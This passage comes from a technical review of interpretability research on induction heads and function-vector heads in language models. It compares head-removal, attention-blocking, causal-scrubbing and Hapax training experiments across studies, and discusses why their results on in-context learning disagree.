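| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs with four labels, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 65.4 | 76.8 |

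Blocking the pattern did nearly as much damage as removing the heads in the Llama model, and slightly more in InternLM2-20B. The difference grew when the researchers blocked the pattern in 3% of InternLM2-20B's heads, which lowered accuracy on repeated letters to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when they removed those heads. They conclude that the heads depend on this pattern to work.

Softmax may also explain the extra damage. Attention weights must still sum to 1, so a blocked head shifts its attention to other positions and writes information from those positions instead. Removing a head only replaces its output with its average output. The blocked heads may therefore have added misleading information as well as losing useful information.

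The blocking experiment is good evidence that these heads get important information from the positions in the induction pattern, but it doesn't establish what that information is. Blocking attention to the labels would also disrupt a head that uses them to identify the task, even if that head never raised a label's logit. Measuring each head's direct effect on the logits of "Foo" and "Bar" would help distinguish such a head from one that copies labels.

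Removal also reduced performance on natural text. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much accuracy improved when the model was given ten examples instead of none. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether sentences were subjective, removing the top 1% of heads cut this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. In hate speech detection, however, removing the selected heads caused no greater loss than removing random ones. They did not repeat the blocking experiment on natural text.

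#### Causal scrubbing in a two-layer model

Even when heads have both an induction pattern and an effect when removed, the usual account of how they work may be incomplete. L1H5 and L1H6 have an induction pattern in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. On positions where induction tends to help, replacing both heads' outputs with their outputs on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213.

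In the usual account, the query comes from the current token, the key from an earlier head that recorded the previous token, and the value from the attended token. The researchers tested this with causal scrubbing, which replaces every input that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with its value on another text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's performance should not change. They measured how much of the 0.053 difference in loss remained intact:

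| Inputs restricted to the usual account | Share of the heads' benefit kept |
|---|---|
| Queries only | 51% |
| Keys only | 79% |
| Values only | 90% |
| All three | 35% |

The value result supports the idea that the heads mostly copy the attended token. The account of how they find that token was much less accurate. Performance improved when the researchers let queries and keys use the current token and the two before it, which allows the heads to match more than one token. Some first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token, which changes the induction heads' queries. A hypothesis that included these effects kept 86% of the benefit, and also correcting for unusual behaviour around quotation marks and a few common words raised this to 89%.

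These two heads are therefore real induction heads on the texts tested, but their effect depends on more than a match with one earlier token.

### Redundancy among similar heads

Doan and colleagues repeated Crosbie and Shutova's tasks on Llama-3.1-8B with ten examples per prompt. Removing the head with the highest pattern score had little effect. Removing the top three or more reduced the model's accuracy on patterned inputs by 75.4 to 76.7 percentage points on the letter tasks and 53.1 to 63.2 points on the word tasks.

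The obvious interpretation is that the heads do similar work, so the others are enough when one is missing. Later components could also compensate for the missing head through self-repair. But because Doan and colleagues removed the heads in order of their scores, it is also possible that the first head does little for the task while the second or third does a great deal. Removing the second and third heads, with and without the first, would test this.

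On the letter tasks, the drop for patterned inputs overstates the loss in overall accuracy, because removing three heads improved the model's answers for inputs without a pattern. This suggests that the model shifted towards the "no pattern" label. The researchers also set the heads' attention weights to zero, which removes their output entirely, and saw broken answers when they removed more heads. Qwen2.5-7B showed a smoother decline in the same experiment.

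Crosbie and Shutova's results contain a similar jump. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B labelled one set of word pairs correctly 99.4% of the time. Removing about 10 heads lowered this only to 96.2%, but removing about 31 lowered it to 69.4%. Redundancy would explain the jump, but the additional heads may simply include the ones that matter most.

#### Adding practice in copying

Sabry and Belz (*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, 2025) tested whether training a model to copy makes it depend more on its induction heads. They trained models of three sizes on ordinary text, and used the same amount of computation to train others on text mixed with copying exercises. Each exercise consisted of 20 random tokens, a space and the same 20 tokens again. The exercises were common at first and disappeared by the end of training.

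They then removed the highest-scoring 2% of induction heads in each layer. Since no layer had more than 24 heads, this must have meant one head per layer, or about 4 to 8% of all heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on a set of short tasks that the model had to learn from ten examples:

| Model size | Ordinary training, top heads removed | Ordinary training, random heads removed | Copying exercises, top heads removed | Copying exercises, random heads removed |
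|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every model size, removing the top heads did more damage after ordinary training than after training with copying exercises. Sabry and Belz suggest that the copying exercises produced more induction heads than the model needed, so the remaining ones could act as backups.

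Their data support this only weakly. Removing random heads changed accuracy by up to 17%, so the measurements are noisy. Subtracting the effect of random removal reverses the result for the middle size, where the model trained on copying exercises loses 14.1 points and the ordinary model loses 10.4. At 1 billion parameters, the ordinary model had 12 selected heads with a positive induction score and the model trained on copying exercises had only 6, so a larger number of backup heads can't easily explain why the second model lost less accuracy.

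The experiment shows that a strong induction pattern does not reliably indicate how much a model depends on a head. Redundancy is one possible reason, but the researchers did not remove groups of suspected backup heads to test it.

### Tasks that do not need copying

A model can lose its ability to copy tokens and still do well on a task that doesn't require it. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished ordinary induction heads, which copy individual tokens, from "concept" induction heads, which copy whole words that may span several tokens. The concept heads were responsible for tasks such as translating words, while ordinary induction heads were vital for copying nonsense, which has no meaning to carry over.

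Removing the ordinary induction heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. A test that accepts any answer with the right meaning could miss this effect.

#### Function-vector heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with heads that write function vectors, which represent the task the model should perform. In a prompt that lists several countries with their capitals and ends with a new country, the task is to name the new country's capital. Adding a task's function vector to a run without useful examples can make the model perform that task.

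Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads as follows:

1. Run the model on prompts with correct examples of a task and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, but replace one head's output with its average from the correct prompts.
4. Measure how much this raises the model's score for the right answer, and average over prompts and tasks.

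The study covered 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores were still related: in most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

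This is a problem for removal experiments, because heads chosen for their induction pattern may include some that matter for a different reason. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the removals, skipping any head in the top 2% by function-vector score when they removed induction heads, and any in the top 2% by induction score when they removed function-vector heads.

They tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each and removed between 1 and 20% of heads. Without the exclusion rule, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. With the rule, removing them lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially. In the smallest model, removing either type of head had similar effects.

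Yin and Steinhardt's comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect, because they chose these heads by their effect on tasks learned from examples but chose induction heads by their attention to random tokens. They used separate tasks for selection and testing, so a head can't score well merely because it helps with one particular task. Even so, heads selected for a causal effect on some tasks are likely to affect similar ones. The exclusion rule also removes heads already known to have that effect from the induction group, which makes a small measured effect for that group more likely.

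In the larger models, once the strongest function-vector heads were excluded, heads with an induction pattern mattered no more for these tasks than random heads, so the pattern alone did not show that a head was important for them.

Removing the same induction heads hardly changed accuracy on the 19 tasks, but it did affect another measure. Yin and Steinhardt calculated how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which reflects how well the model uses a longer context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed this difference more than removing function-vector heads did.

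This measure also reflects more than copying. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads seemed to increase it, probably because some tokens can be predicted both from general knowledge and from the earlier text. If a removal damages prediction from general knowledge, the earlier text becomes useful for more tokens.

#### Why removal studies disagree

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova. Crosbie and Shutova's labels, such as "Foo" and "Bar", appear in the examples, so a model can use an induction head to retrieve the answer. Most of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks come from a collection that also includes questions such as what a country's capital is, where the answer may not appear in the prompt.

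Crosbie and Shutova also did not control for function-vector heads. Their selected heads may therefore have included some that encode the task, and removing these would add to the drop in performance. Applying the exclusion rule to the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would show how much of the drop comes from heads that are only induction heads.

Şahin and colleagues found that accuracy can depend strongly on whether the examples can include the right answer. They gave their normally trained model five examples of each task. Accuracy on classifying sentiment was 64.6% when the examples could include the answer and 2.7% when they could not. Accuracy on capitals was similar in both cases, at 29.6% and 30.7% respectively.

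The sentiment result is an extreme case because, when a task has only a few possible labels, leaving out the right one makes every example point to a wrong answer. But the contrast with capitals shows that copying can help much more in one task than in another, even when both involve learning from examples.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

Şahin and colleagues also trained a model with a method that discourages induction. They call it Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. When a pair AB repeats in the context, the second B does not count towards the training loss, though it stays in the model's input. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

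By the end of training, the Hapax model's accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than the normally trained model's. Training on fewer tokens did not cause this difference. After 5,000 steps, the normal model was 93.7% accurate, a model with the same number of randomly chosen tokens left out was 93.5% accurate, and the Hapax model was 13.3% accurate.

Only 1 of the Hapax model's 128 heads ever reached a pattern score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the normal model. The Hapax model still learned tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. Its accuracy averaged 22.1% over 34 such tasks, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. On the capitals task, the Hapax model scored 42.3% and the normal model scored 30.7%. Function-vector heads also formed in the Hapax model and remained important for these tasks.

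The Hapax result is the strongest evidence that some learning from examples needs little token copying, because the experiment changes how the model develops instead of damaging a trained one. It also counts against the idea that function-vector heads can form only after many strong induction heads have formed. Yin and Steinhardt had speculated that induction heads help function-vector heads develop, because many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. The main Hapax comparison used one random seed, although two additional runs of each kind showed similar trends. One head with a strong induction pattern also remained, so the experiment does not show that the model can do without induction entirely.

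### Heads whose output serves another purpose

In the Hapax model, 6 of the 10 heads with the highest pattern scores behaved like anti-induction heads, suppressing the token they attended to. In the normal model, 2 of the top 10 did.

The training rule encourages such heads to form. Suppose the text contains AB and then another A. Hapax leaves the next token out of the loss if it is B, and includes it if it is a token that has not followed A before. B is therefore never the correct answer when the next token is included, so lowering B's logit always reduces the loss. A head can do this by attending to the earlier B and suppressing it.

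Hapax thus removes the reward for copying but also rewards the model for not repeating itself. This fits the finding that the model became worse at continuing repeated natural text as training went on. It could also explain why some induction patterns survive, since a head that suppresses B has to find B just as a copying head does.

Şahin and colleagues investigated another explanation, that some heads tend towards the pattern before any training. They took a model with random parameters and inserted the output of one early layer from a partly trained model. That layer contained heads that record the previous token. The highest pattern score in the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the top five for this pattern after normal training. The scores are low, so this can explain at most a slight initial tendency, but it shows that the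 pattern can begin to appear before a head has learned any use for it.

Removing a whole group of heads is also harder to interpret when some of them copy and others suppress. If eight heads raise the right token's logit and two lower it, removing all ten measures only the net effect, which can be small even when every head has a large effect. Researchers should therefore measure the sign of each head's effect before removing the heads together.

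The attention pattern of function-vector heads can also be misleading about their purpose. These heads tend to have fairly high induction scores, but some may attend to B to represent the relation between A and B, not to copy B. Yin and Steinhardt found results consistent with this but did not test what each head takes from the attended position. L5H5 and L6H9 in GPT-2 Small provide better evidence of a second use, because on IOI sentences later heads use their output as a pointer to a name's position.

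### Whether any of these heads are idle

None of these experiments shows that a head with a strong induction pattern does nothing. The head that Doan and colleagues removed from Llama-3.1-8B might do nothing on their tasks, but they did not measure its direct effect or remove the heads below it while keeping it in place. The induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied had little effect on task accuracy as a group, but they affected how much the models benefited from longer contexts.

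The best candidates may be heads that learned to copy when copying was useful and were no longer needed later. Sabry and Belz's copying exercises disappeared during training, so some heads could have kept the pattern after the model stopped relying on them. This would also explain why removing them did less damage. One could test this by tracking each head's pattern score and its direct effect on the repeated token through training. If the pattern persisted while the direct effect fell to zero, that would suggest the head was idle, unless a later head had begun to use its output.
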